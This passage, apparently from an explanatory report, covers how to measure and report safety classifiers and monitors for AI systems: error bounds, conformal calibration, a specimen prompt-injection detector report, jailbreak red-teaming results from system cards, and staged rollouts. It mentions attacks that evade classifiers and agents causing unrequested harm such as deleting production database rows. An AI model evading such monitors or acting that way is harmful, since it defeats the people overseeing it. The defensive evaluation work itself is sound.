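(1 − *e*) × *f* + *e* × *u*

Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between (1 − *e*)*f* and (1 − *e*)*f* + *e*. The test results can't narrow this range, because the test included no items of the unfamiliar kind.

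If *e* is 2% for auto mode, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.39% to 2.39%. When 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, precision falls from 17% to about 3% at the upper end of that range. The table compares this with the other errors, keeping recall at its measured value.

| Source of error | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 17% |
| Sampling error in the 10,000 calls | 0.29% to 0.54% | 13% to 22% |
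| Ten harmful calls counted as harmless | 0.32% | 21% |
| 2% unfamiliar actions, flagged at 31.9% | 1.03% | 7% |
| 2% unfamiliar actions, flagged at any rate | 0.39% to 2.39% | 3% to 17% |

The last row is a worst case, because the classifier is unlikely to flag every unfamiliar action. The row above it uses the false-positive rate that Ji and colleagues measured on the harmless actions in their ambiguous tasks, and the overall false-positive rate still more than doubles.

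A larger sample of employee calls would not help much. With a million calls, sampling error would shrink to about a hundredth of a percentage point, but the worst case would still be 2.39%. If only 0.14% of harmless actions, or about one in 700, were unfamiliar, they could raise the false-positive rate as much as sampling error could with 10,000 calls. A team that already has 10,000 ordinary calls would therefore benefit more from finding customers whose work is missing from the sample than from collecting more employee calls.

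In Claude Code, an unfamiliar action might be copying files to a company's own storage. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository in which the agent is working, and a company has to add its own storage services and internal websites. If a new customer skips this step, its agents may copy files to company storage all day, and the classifier could treat every copy as a leak. Anthropic doesn't say whether the employees in its test had configured their trusted services.

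The same reasoning applies to recall. If a fifth of the harmful actions in production are unlike the 52 in the test, recall could be anywhere from 66% to 86%. The width of these ranges depends entirely on the share of unfamiliar actions, which the team has to estimate from what it knows about its customers and attackers. It is better to calculate the bounds for several shares than to defend a single estimate.

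### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee about the false-positive rate. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to classifiers that screen email for phishing and spam. The team first freezes the classifier and runs it on *n* harmless items that it has not used for training or tuning. For each new item, it then calculates

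*p* = (1 + the number of calibration items that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

The classifier flags the item if *p* is no greater than the target rate. With 2,000 calibration items and a target of 1%, it flags an item if no more than 19 of them score as high or higher.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new harmless item with any calibration item would not change the probabilities. Random draws from the same stream satisfy this condition. A new harmless item is then equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 20 is 20/2,001, just under 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores and however bad the classifier is, and ties can only lower the chance that the rule flags a harmless item.

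Bista and colleagues compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones chosen on a validation set, using a 1% target and about 8,000 test emails. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing. It flagged 4.0% of the legitimate test emails at the ordinary threshold and 0.8% at the conformal one, while its recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the false-positive rate fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%.

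GPT-4o lost so much recall because it gave only ten different scores, so moving the threshold by one step changed the decision on many emails at once. When Bista and colleagues ran a more random version of GPT-4o three times per email and averaged the results, they got 105 different scores, and recall was 73.2% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Conformal calibration doesn't improve a classifier's ranking of items. Someone who already had the test labels could have picked the same thresholds by hand.

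The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a threshold that is too low. With 100 calibration emails, a fine-tuned BERT classifier had an average false-positive rate of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some sets led to rates above the 1% target. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points, and Bista and colleagues recommend using at least that many. With fewer than 99 emails, *p* can never be as low as 1%, so the classifier would flag nothing.

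Exchangeability is hard to ensure before launch. When Bista and colleagues calibrated the BERT classifier on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on those from SpamAssassin, another public collection, its false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the target. They show that the rate in such cases is at most the target plus the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference between them in the probability that an item falls in any given set. If 2% of harmless production traffic is of an untested kind and the rest matches the calibration items, that distance is at most 2%, so a 1% target guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 3%. Conformal calibration provides a guaranteed rate instead of a measured one, but the allowance for unfamiliar traffic is as large as before.

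Mislabelled items weaken this guarantee less. A few harmful items mislabelled as benign in the calibration set will probably have high scores and push the threshold up, which lowers both the false-positive rate and recall. The method doesn't guarantee recall even when the labels are correct, so attackers can evade the classifier without violating the guarantee.

A team could not apply the method directly to auto mode's second stage, which blocks or allows an action without giving a score. The team would need to derive a score, perhaps by running the stage several times and counting how often it blocks the action. It would also have to recalibrate after every change to the model or its instructions. If it calibrated on employees' tool calls, the guarantee would hold only for those calls.

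## Writing the pre-launch report

A pre-launch report should give readers outside the team enough information to recalculate its rates and substitute their own assumptions about traffic. This requires careful record-keeping more than new statistical methods. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, concludes that publishing class counts and the source of the data alongside error rates would often make a comparison interpretable.

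| Entry | What the team writes down | What a reader could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and threshold | The build, its instructions, the cut-off score, and what happens to a flagged item | Whether the product will run what the team tested |
| Policy | The definition of harm, with its version number | Whether a disputed decision is an error |
| Unit of analysis | Message, action, session, account or group | Whether two rates are comparable |
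| Origin and date of each test set | Who produced the items, when, and whether the classifier could have trained on them | Whether high recall reflects familiarity |
| Raw counts with intervals | Items tested and items flagged | How far chance could have moved the rate |
| Results by source | One row for each test set | Which set produced a good average |
| Precision over a range of prevalence | The range, and the two rates behind the calculation | What share of flags will be correct in other traffic |
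| Absent populations | Groups of users with no items in the test | Where the false-positive rate is a guess |
| Untested attacks | Kinds of attack that the team left out | Where recall is a guess |
| Deferred claims | Each claim that needs real use, and the data that could settle it | What the launch decision takes on trust |

The first entry in the report has to define what counts as a flag. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence that can allow an item, deny it or refer it for a further decision. If referrals count as flags, its recall in one run was 94.77% and its false-positive rate was 11.70%. If only denials count, recall in that run was 0.80% and the false-positive rate was 1.51%, so the defence denied a larger share of harmless items than of attacks.

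Reporting each test set in a separate row matters because results can differ between sets by much more than sampling error. One monitor in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) had a false-positive rate of 0.7% on one set (95% interval 0.4% to 1.0%) and 16.1% on another (14.7% to 17.7%).

### A specimen

This example is for a fictional prompt-injection detector. It screens about 50,000 items a day that an AI assistant reads for small firms.

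| Entry | Detector 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Version and threshold | Build of September 7, 2026. It flags scores of 0.92 or higher. This threshold flagged 25 of 5,000 separate harmless items (0.5%). |
| Effect of a flag | The user sees a warning and has to confirm before the assistant acts on the item. |
| Policy | Version 3, September 1, 2026. An item is harmful if it contains text meant to make the assistant do something its user did not ask for. |
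| Unit of analysis | One email or document, at most one per thread |
| Absent populations | Hospitals, law firms, and anyone writing in a language other than English |
| Untested attacks | Text inside images; attacks split over several items, sessions or agents |
| Deferred claims | The prevalence of injections, the precision of real flags, whether users heed warnings, how attackers respond |
| Registered forecast | The detector will flag 0.77% of items in the 14 days after launch on October 19 (range 0.49% to 1.76%). The team will check on November 2. |
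| Rollback | If the detector flags more than 1.8% of items over any seven days, the team turns off the warnings, and the assistant asks before every outside action. |

| Test set | Origin | Items | Flagged | Rate (95% Wilson interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' mail and documents | June to August 2026 | 6,000 | 12 | 0.20% (0.11% to 0.35%) |
| Prospective customers' documents | Three accounting firms, August 2026 | 4,000 | 28 | 0.70% (0.48% to 1.01%) |
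| Hard negatives | Articles and training emails about security, August 2026 | 300 | 45 | 15.0% (11.4% to 19.5%) |
| Public attacks | Three collections from 2024 and 2025, none used in training | 400 | 372 | 93.0% (90.1% to 95.1%) |
| Private attacks | Written by an outside company, September 2026 | 200 | 140 | 70.0% (63.3% to 75.9%) |
| Adaptive attacks | Same company, up to ten revisions each | 50 | 19 in every version | 38.0% (25.9% to 51.8%) |

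| Injections | Precision | Range from the interval ends | Flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 39% to 61% | 697 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 6% to 14% | 385 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.5% | 353 |

The precision figures use recall on the private attacks and the false-positive rate on the prospective customers' documents, and the first is 100 times the second. With the public attacks and the employees' mail, the ratio would be 465 (93% divided by 0.20%), and precision at 1 injection in 1,000 would be 32% instead of 9%. The team used the customers' documents because they are closer to the traffic it expects. But they come from only three firms, and the interval does not account for how much a fourth might differ.

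### Four overclaims

"99% precise" would be accurate for this detector on a test set with equal numbers of injections and harmless items, because its recall is 100 times its false positive rate. But precision depends on prevalence, which the claim omits. A supportable version is "If 1 in 1,000 items is an injection, we expect about 9% of flags to be correct, and if 1 in 100 is, about 50%." That version also needs the counts behind the recall and false positive rate, and the names of the test sets they came from.

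Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, give similar advice about detectors of faked video and audio. They want anyone who claims a detector is "99% accurate" to report which generators made the fakes, the channel conditions, the operating point and the base rate. In their worked example, the same defence has a precision of 47.6% or 0.9%, depending on how common attacks are. They also ask for a comparison with having no defence, because some recipients would have refused the attacker anyway. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it on real calls.

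"Blocks all known attacks" is false for the specimen detector, which missed 28 public attacks and attaches warnings instead of blocking. The team could write, "Version 2.1 flagged 372 of 400 attacks from three public collections, listed in the appendix." To support that claim, the team needs a dated list of the attacks and the detector's decision on each. If red-teamers searched for new attacks, the report should state how much effort they made and what would have counted as success. For example, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack on its newer classifiers got answers to all eight target questions with detail comparable to an undefended model's.

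A perfect score can easily lead to an overclaim. The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was based on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, the result is consistent with an attack success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. The article also reports that 2.0% of attacks in a more general test succeeded within 15 attempts.

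The claim "Detects multi-agent attacks" has no support in the specimen, because the detector reads one item at a time and the team tested it only that way. An accurate sentence would be "We have not tested attacks spread over several agents or sessions." To claim that the detector catches such attacks, the team would need to run complete scripted attacks and report the point at which it flagged each one, along with its false positives on harmless teams of agents. Before Astra's release, OpenAI stated that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That statement concerns one attack whose course was already known. To make it checkable, OpenAI would need to state which safeguard stops the recorded attack, at which step, and how often that safeguard interrupts ordinary work.

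Calling a detector "production-ready" is a decision, not a measurement, because readiness depends on what a flag does and who will use the product. The specimen team could write, "We recommend launching version 2.1 for English-language accounting firms, with flags that trigger warnings. We do not recommend automatic deletion." To support this recommendation, the team needs a launch criterion that it wrote before the test, the results against that criterion, and a rollback plan.

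### Registered forecasts

In a registered forecast, the team records a predicted number before launch, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates. The forecast also needs a range, a measurement procedure, a date for checking it, and a result that would trigger a rollback. The team should store it where any edit would be noticed.

The specimen's flag rate of 0.77% assumes that 1 item in 1,000 is an injection. At that rate, correct flags make up 0.07% of all items and false flags make up 0.70%. The bottom of the range combines 1 injection in 10,000 with the lower ends of both intervals, and the top combines 1 in 100 with the upper ends. The team calculates the observed rate by dividing the number of items that score 0.92 or higher by the number the detector screened, including duplicates in both counts. If the team removed duplicates after seeing the result, it could bring a bad rate back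 inside the range.

A flag rate above the range would mean that real documents differ from the test documents or that injections are more common than 1 in 100. The team should also investigate a rate below 0.49%, because some text may not be reaching the detector. The forecast can't reveal missed injections, so the team needs another trigger for investigating those, such as one confirmed injection that got past the detector and caused a loss.

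The rollback rule must be precise enough that nobody can argue about it afterwards. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) sets such a rule for its own experiment by requiring the one-sided exact 95% upper bound on the false-admission rate to be at most 0.20. Meeting this requirement takes at least 14 independent tests, even with no failures. Under the protocol, a good result on another measure cannot compensate for a failure on this one.

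### Official guidance and safety cases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Document the evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

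A test report like the specimen mostly serves the third step. AISI also recommends that outsiders gather the evidence or assess it.

A safety case joins such steps into one argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. Its main claim is that the expected harm from the assistant stays below a threshold.

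Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many answers each person gets and how long it takes. A separate test measures how long an account ban delays an attacker, and the developer adds that delay to the red-teamers' results.

The developer then uses a model to convert time into risk. Suppose a novice using an assistant without safeguards would reach a 5% chance of success after 30 days, and evading the safeguards to make the same requests would take another 60 days. With safeguards, the novice reaches 5% only after 90 days, and fewer people will persist that long. Expected yearly harm is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the damage per success and by the chance of success, averaged over how long people are willing to try. The developer subtracts the harm expected without any assistant.

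Recall alone does not measure how much protection a classifier adds. A classifier that catches 95% of attempts may add little protection if an attacker can easily retry until one passes.

The case also commits the developer to correcting problems within one month, because in a simulation where all safeguards suddenly fail, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and much of the case rests on expert judgement. They add that such a case is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm. This limits its use for prompt injection, where an assistant may do all the damage by forwarding one confidential file.

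Other guidance deals more directly with what a test report should contain. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends shared benchmarks, false-positive rates on benign prompts, and separate results for each major deployment configuration. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that each included useful details missing from the other two.

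### What recent system cards disclose

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes results for a two-stage cybersecurity monitor. The first stage picks out content about cybersecurity, with a threshold set for at least 90% recall. The second checks whether that content is harmful or high-risk. The second stage had 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision on user prompts, and 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision on the model's responses.

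OpenAI says experts labelled the second stage's test items, which included borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The card omits counts and intervals for these results, as well as the share of items that were harmful. The implied false-positive rate depends heavily on that share. The monitor flagged about 15% of the harmless user prompts if 10% of all user prompts were harmful, and about 57% if 30% were.

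The card gives more detail about failures. Red-teamers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and another campaign confirmed 132 misses. AISI developed a jailbreak in about ten hours that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests within 200 tries. Hours of testing are therefore hard to interpret unless the report describes the testers' skill. OpenAI acknowledges that it changed the monitor's configuration during the campaigns and has since revised the policy behind the labels, so some of the 132 misses might no longer count as misses.

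OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. But these tests ran without the production classifiers, so they measure the model alone. In the card's dated change log, OpenAI discloses that it corrected some health results after finding a misconfiguration.

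Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports separately on how much cyber misuse the model's safeguards cover and how well they resist attack. It states that evaluations include safeguards unless otherwise specified. Because it contrasts these tests with tests of a "helpful-only" version of the model, "safeguards" could mean safety training, external classifiers or both. Naming the components switched on in each test would make the meaning clear.

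An earlier card shows why GovAI wants results for each configuration. One figure for the whole model would have hidden the difference between Claude Opus 4.6's results in a coding environment and in a graphical interface. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a prompt injection against the model failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

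### Deciding when the range is wide

A manager who must decide by Friday can still use a precision "between 0.6% and 61%" by checking whether the decision would change anywhere in that range. A single number would be easier to use, but only because someone else had already chosen the prevalence.

The specimen detector should launch with warnings in every case in the precision table. Suppose a false warning wastes ten seconds of a user's time and a successful injection wastes an eight-hour working day. In the table's worst case, users see about 160 false warnings for each correct one, which waste 27 minutes. Even if only one in ten correct warnings prevents an injection that would have succeeded, users lose less than four and a half hours for each working day saved. The false-positive rate would have to reach about 1.8% before warnings wasted more time than they saved, so the team chose that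 figure for its rollback. If the company requires 90% precision for automatic deletion, the detector should not delete anything in any of these cases, because it misses that requirement even at 1 injection in 100.

Whether human review is worthwhile, however, depends on how common injections are in real traffic. Suppose reading a flag takes three minutes and the company will spend an hour of staff time to find one injection. Then at least 1 flag in 20, or 5%, must be correct. Review is worthwhile at 1 injection in 1,000, where precision is at least 6%, but not at 1 in 10,000, where it is at most 1.5%. With the measured rates, the break-even point is about 1 in 1,900, and further tests on the existing sets would not show whether injections in real traffic are more or less common than that.

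The company can launch with warnings and postpone hiring reviewers until it has read a random sample of real flags. It could also have people review only the flags where the assistant is about to send money or files. Ho and colleagues point out that restricting checks to high-value decisions can raise the share of attacks among the cases checked, which in turn raises precision.

Relying only on worst cases can also mislead a team. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. So the specimen lists the precision calculated from the measured rates beside each range, to show the manager how much a decision not to launch would be based on evidence and how much on caution.

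## What the first real traffic can settle

The specimen report left four questions to be answered in real use: how common injections are, how many real flags are correct, whether users heed the warnings, and how attackers respond. A team cannot answer all four at once, because some require a classifier that interrupts users and others require one that does not. It can release the classifier in stages instead. In shadow mode, the classifier runs on live traffic and records its decisions, but nobody acts on them. In a limited release, it acts on some users' requests, and under full enforcement it acts on everyone's.

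| Stage | Deferred claims it can test | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Flags per day, the precision of real flags, the false-positive rate, a minimum for prevalence | How anyone reacts to a flag |
| Limited release | Whether users heed a warning, rephrase or leave | How attackers respond, if few of them are in the group |
| Full enforcement | How attackers change their methods, whether the flag rate stays stable | What the blocked requests would have led to |

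Shadow mode lets harmful requests through, so a team will usually keep its existing safeguards running. Those safeguards also keep some traffic from reaching the new classifier. If an older filter stops a request, the model never writes a reply, so a new output classifier has nothing to examine.

A limited release is most informative when the team chooses the accounts at random and keeps the classifier in shadow mode for the rest. Any later difference between the groups, beyond chance, is then due to the classifier's interventions. Anthropic instead staged auto mode by customer type, and enterprise and cloud customers still had to opt in after it became the default on other plans. This gave administrators time to review the change, but a difference in block rates between the groups could reflect differences in the work they do.

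### Shadow results from Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic ran Constitutional Classifiers++, the successor to its 2025 classifiers, in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A probe that uses little compute reads the model's internal activations during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries.

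The 0.05% flag rate includes correct flags, so it is not a false-positive rate, but it limits how high that rate could be. Even if every flag was wrong, the system flagged only about 1 in 2,000 harmless queries. A low flag rate sets no minimum for recall, since a classifier that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero and miss every harmful query.

Anthropic compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% it reported for the 2025 system, but the earlier figure was an increase in refusals, measured on different traffic. When Anthropic rebuilt the older design for the new study, the rebuilt version refused 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the apparent improvement disappears in the closer comparison. The new system has clearer advantages in computing overhead, which is 3.5% of the older design's, and in robustness. Red-teamers found about 0.005 serious vulnerabilities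 per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the older design.

The study also provides a rare check on how well a proxy corpus predicts refusal rates in production. Anthropic set the thresholds of the older design and of a single-classifier design so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the single-classifier design refused 0.038%. The WildChat rate was 1.4 times the production rate for the older design and 2.6 times for the single-classifier design, so the same adjustment could not have corrected both forecasts.

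### A false alarm on the first run

Shadow mode can expose errors that nobody thought to test for. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a detector in a live agent system that produces daily digests and analyses. The detector looks for fabricated output rather than harmful requests. The system had earlier turned an error page into a plausible analysis of a "platform crisis".

In offline testing, the detector's rules caught all six known fabrications and flagged none of four legitimate outputs. On its first shadow run, a rule against repeated filler text flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten content sources, a false alarm that would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the rule that day, before the detector could affect anything. The offline test could not rule out such an error, since zero false alarms on four items is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about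 53%.

Before reading the shadow data, Wu wrote down three conditions for letting the detector change quality scores and alert a person:

- no recurring false alarm remains unfixed
- the detector has at least one confirmed catch or a clean record in shadow mode
- days without flags cost almost nothing

The next 26 days produced no flags, and the detector met all three conditions.

The second condition is lenient, because a broken detector would also have a clean record. Wu encountered two similar faults. Before turning enforcement on, Wu found that the program never loaded the file containing the setting, so changing it would have done nothing. After enforcement was on, an audit found that the code added the detector's verdicts too late to affect the scores. A team can check for such faults by sending a few known test items through the live system and confirming that each triggers the intended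 action.

The detector flagged nothing in 12 recorded days of enforcement. Wu had committed in advance to reporting precision as undefined if there were no flags to divide by. The period also could not show whether the detector would catch a new fabrication, because there may have been none. The study covers one system, and the person who ran it also built and judged the detector. Still, other teams can copy the procedure with little effort, since it needs only two short documents written at the right time.

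### One million requests

When a classifier flags requests, people can read them and easily settle some of the deferred claims. Suppose a service receives one million requests while its classifier runs in shadow mode, and 100 of them are attacks. The classifier has a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the same as auto mode's classifier had in the pre-launch tests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
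|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 4,000 | 995,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 4,083 | 995,917 | 1,000,000 |

At first the team knows only the bottom row, which is enough to check a forecast of the flag rate. To estimate precision, it can read 400 randomly chosen flags, which takes about 20 hours at three minutes each. About eight will be attacks, which puts precision at 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.0% to 3.9%. That interval is narrow enough for many decisions. For example, a company that wants at least one flag in 20 to be correct before it pays for human review knows that this classifier falls short.

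As with the public chat logs, reading the flagged requests also gives the team the false-positive rate, because missed attacks barely change the number of harmless requests. If the team reads all 4,083 flags, it will have confirmed 83 attacks, which sets a minimum for prevalence.

Recall is much harder to estimate, because the 17 missed attacks are somewhere among 995,917 unflagged requests. If the team reads every flagged request and then 10,000 random unflagged ones, it has about an 84% chance of finding none of the missed attacks. By the rule of three, finding none is consistent with up to 3 attacks in every 10,000 unflagged requests, or about 300 in total. After reading more than 14,000 requests, the team could then say only that recall is probably above 83 / (83 + 300), or about 22%.

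Each request in the sample represents about 100 unflagged ones. If the sample happens to include one missed attack, the estimated number of misses therefore rises from zero to about 100, and estimated recall falls from 100% to 45%. Neither estimate is close to the true recall of 83%. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 17 missed attacks, the team would have to read about 161,000 unflagged requests.

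The reviewers would also need to be very accurate. If they mislabel one harmless request in 10,000 as an attack, a sample of 10,000 requests will contain, on average, one mislabeled request and only 0.17 real attacks.

### Verification bias

A team that reviews only flagged traffic can easily report a recall that is far too high. It knows about only the attacks that the classifier caught, so dividing caught attacks by known attacks gives 83/83, or 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. If doctors order a biopsy only when a scan looks suspicious, they never count the tumours that the scan missed.

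Reading a random sample of unflagged requests removes the bias of reading only flagged ones, but only if the team weights the results. If the team finds 83 attacks among all the flagged requests and one more in a random 10,000 unflagged requests, adding up the counts gives a catch rate of 83/84, or 99%. But if those 10,000 are about 1% of the unflagged requests, the one missed attack represents about 100, and the estimated catch rate is about 83/183, or 45%.

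Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, show how to divide a reviewing budget between flagged and unflagged items. They sample the two groups separately and then combine the results:

recall = 1 / (1 + *m* / (*k* × *p*))

Here *p* is the share of reviewed flags that are correct, *m* is the share of reviewed unflagged items that are harmful, and *k* is the ratio of flagged to unflagged items in the traffic.

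An email classifier at Yahoo, for example, flags about 3% of messages. A random sample of 5,000 emails includes only 160 flagged ones, which gives margins of error of 5.3 percentage points for precision and 6.2 for recall. If the team samples flagged and unflagged emails separately, it can bring both margins within 5 points with 4,605 emails, of which 265 are flagged and 4,340 unflagged. For a fixed number of reviews, reviewing more flagged items always reduces the margin of error for precision. For recall, the optimal ratio of flagged to unflagged items is the square root of odds(*m*)/odds(*p*), where *p* is precision and *m* is the share of unflagged items that should have been flagged. A team can estimate this ratio from its pre-launch results.

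In the million-request example, the optimal split is to review about one flagged request for every 35 unflagged ones. With 10,400 reviews, that is about 290 flagged and 10,110 unflagged requests. The unflagged sample would contain only 0.17 missed attacks on average. Shang and colleagues' interval formulas require at least five or ten items of each kind, so they don't work for attacks this rare.

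The team can do better by running a second, differently built classifier over the unflagged requests. Suppose this one has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and catches 10 of the 17 missed attacks. It flags about 1,006 requests, few enough for people to read them all. The team then knows of 93 attacks, so the first classifier's recall on this traffic was at most 83/93, or 89%. The team also has ten missed attacks to study, whereas a random sample of 1,006 unflagged requests would almost certainly have contained none.

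This second check does not raise the minimum for recall. Suppose the team also reads 9,000 of the remaining requests and finds no attacks. The rest could still contain about 330 attacks, so recall could be as low as 20%. The second classifier helps only when it catches attacks that the first one misses, and both may miss an unfamiliar kind of attack.

### What changes when the classifier acts

The rates from shadow mode come from people whose requests the classifier never blocks. Once it starts blocking requests, attackers can try again. If the classifier caught each attempt independently with 83% probability, about 61% of persistent attackers would get through within five attempts. Attackers who learn from each block would succeed more often.

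Harmless users also react to being flagged. Suppose users rephrase once after half of the 4,000 false flags, and the classifier flags half of the new requests. The service then receives 2,000 more requests and 1,000 more flags, and its flag rate rises from 0.41% to 0.51% although the classifier hasn't changed. If blocked users leave instead, the flag rate may fall because they no longer send the requests that the classifier wrongly flags.

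Blocking also prevents reviewers from seeing how the model would have answered a flagged request and what the user would have done next. Shadow mode shows them the answer and sometimes the user's next step. To see some of these outcomes while blocking, the team could let a small random share of flagged requests through, but that is acceptable only when the possible harm is minor.

In Claude Code, some of this information comes from the user, because the program goes back to asking the user to approve actions after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But approval is weak evidence that a block was a mistake. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and believes many do so by reflex.

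OpenAI's safeguards for Codex illustrate how little outsiders can learn about false positives once a classifier's decisions are enforced. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI introduced monitors that reroute requests that show signs of dangerous cyber activity to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber skills. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI expects "a very small portion of traffic" to be affected. That forecast is difficult to check without a number, and it could be true even if the monitors seriously disrupted security work. If 1% of requests came from security professionals and the monitors rerouted a fifth of those and nothing else, only 0.2% of all traffic would be affected.

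OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors may sometimes flag legitimate work, and it asks users to report mistakes through a feedback command. A report can prove that a particular false flag occurred and help engineers find its cause, but a count of reports does not give a false-positive rate, because users can report only the mistakes they notice. At launch, only a test version of the Codex command-line program showed a notice when it rerouted a request, with other versions due to follow within days. Complaints could therefore have risen as the notices spread, even if the monitors made no more mistakes than before.

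Complaints could also fall without the monitors becoming more accurate, because users who verify their identity can join a programme that restores their access. Those whose work resembles an attack are the most likely to need it. The monitors could also affect whole accounts, so one mistake might reroute many requests from the same person. To estimate the rate of mistaken rerouting, OpenAI would need to review a random sample of rerouted requests and report affected requests and accounts separately.

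### Auto mode's flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval shows how selection can affect evidence from real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Among these flagged sessions, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm.

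A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic counted a severity of at least 7 as serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found that auto mode did better at every severity level tested, so the result does not depend on that cut-off.

The result could depend on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session, which Anthropic does not report. Suppose they flagged 1% of manually approved sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Counting only the harm found through flags, serious unrequested harm would appear in 0.063% of all manually approved sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Auto mode could have the higher flag rate if blocked actions made its sessions more likely to be flagged, even though the block had prevented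 the harm.

If the safety systems flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode's advantage would remain. Anthropic could resolve the uncertainty by grading a random sample of all sessions in each mode, or by publishing the share its systems flagged. The result would still apply only to Claude Code. In an October 22, 2026 update, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, and noted that its published data were specific to Claude Code.

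### Drift alarms

Even a good estimate from the first month becomes outdated as traffic changes. A drift alarm monitors for such changes without labelled requests. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. For each possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and the alarm goes off when this statistic exceeds a threshold. Leong set the threshold so that about 97% of 50 harmless streams never reached it.

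The test had 800 runs covering four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 examples from another collection, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The alarm went off in every run. Leong counted 694 runs (86.8%) as valid detections because the alarm came after the change and stayed silent on a separate harmless stream. It went off before the change in 68 runs and on the harmless stream in 45 (5.6%). Seven runs had both errors. With the 100-score window, valid alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

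These changes were much larger than most services will see, since every item after the switch came from the new collection. In a simulation with partial changes, the same kind of alarm detected the change 80% of the time only when new items made up at least 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, a method that accumulates small deviations, detected a 4% change, the smallest Leong tested, after about 930 prompts. In the million-request example, attacks make up 0.01% of traffic, so they could become a hundred times more common and still make up only 1%.

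An alarm based on scores also misses attacks that the classifier scores as harmless. Leong used 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to fool one of the classifiers. An alarm on that classifier's scores detected them in 2 of 40 runs, while an alarm on another classifier's scores detected them in 14 of 40.

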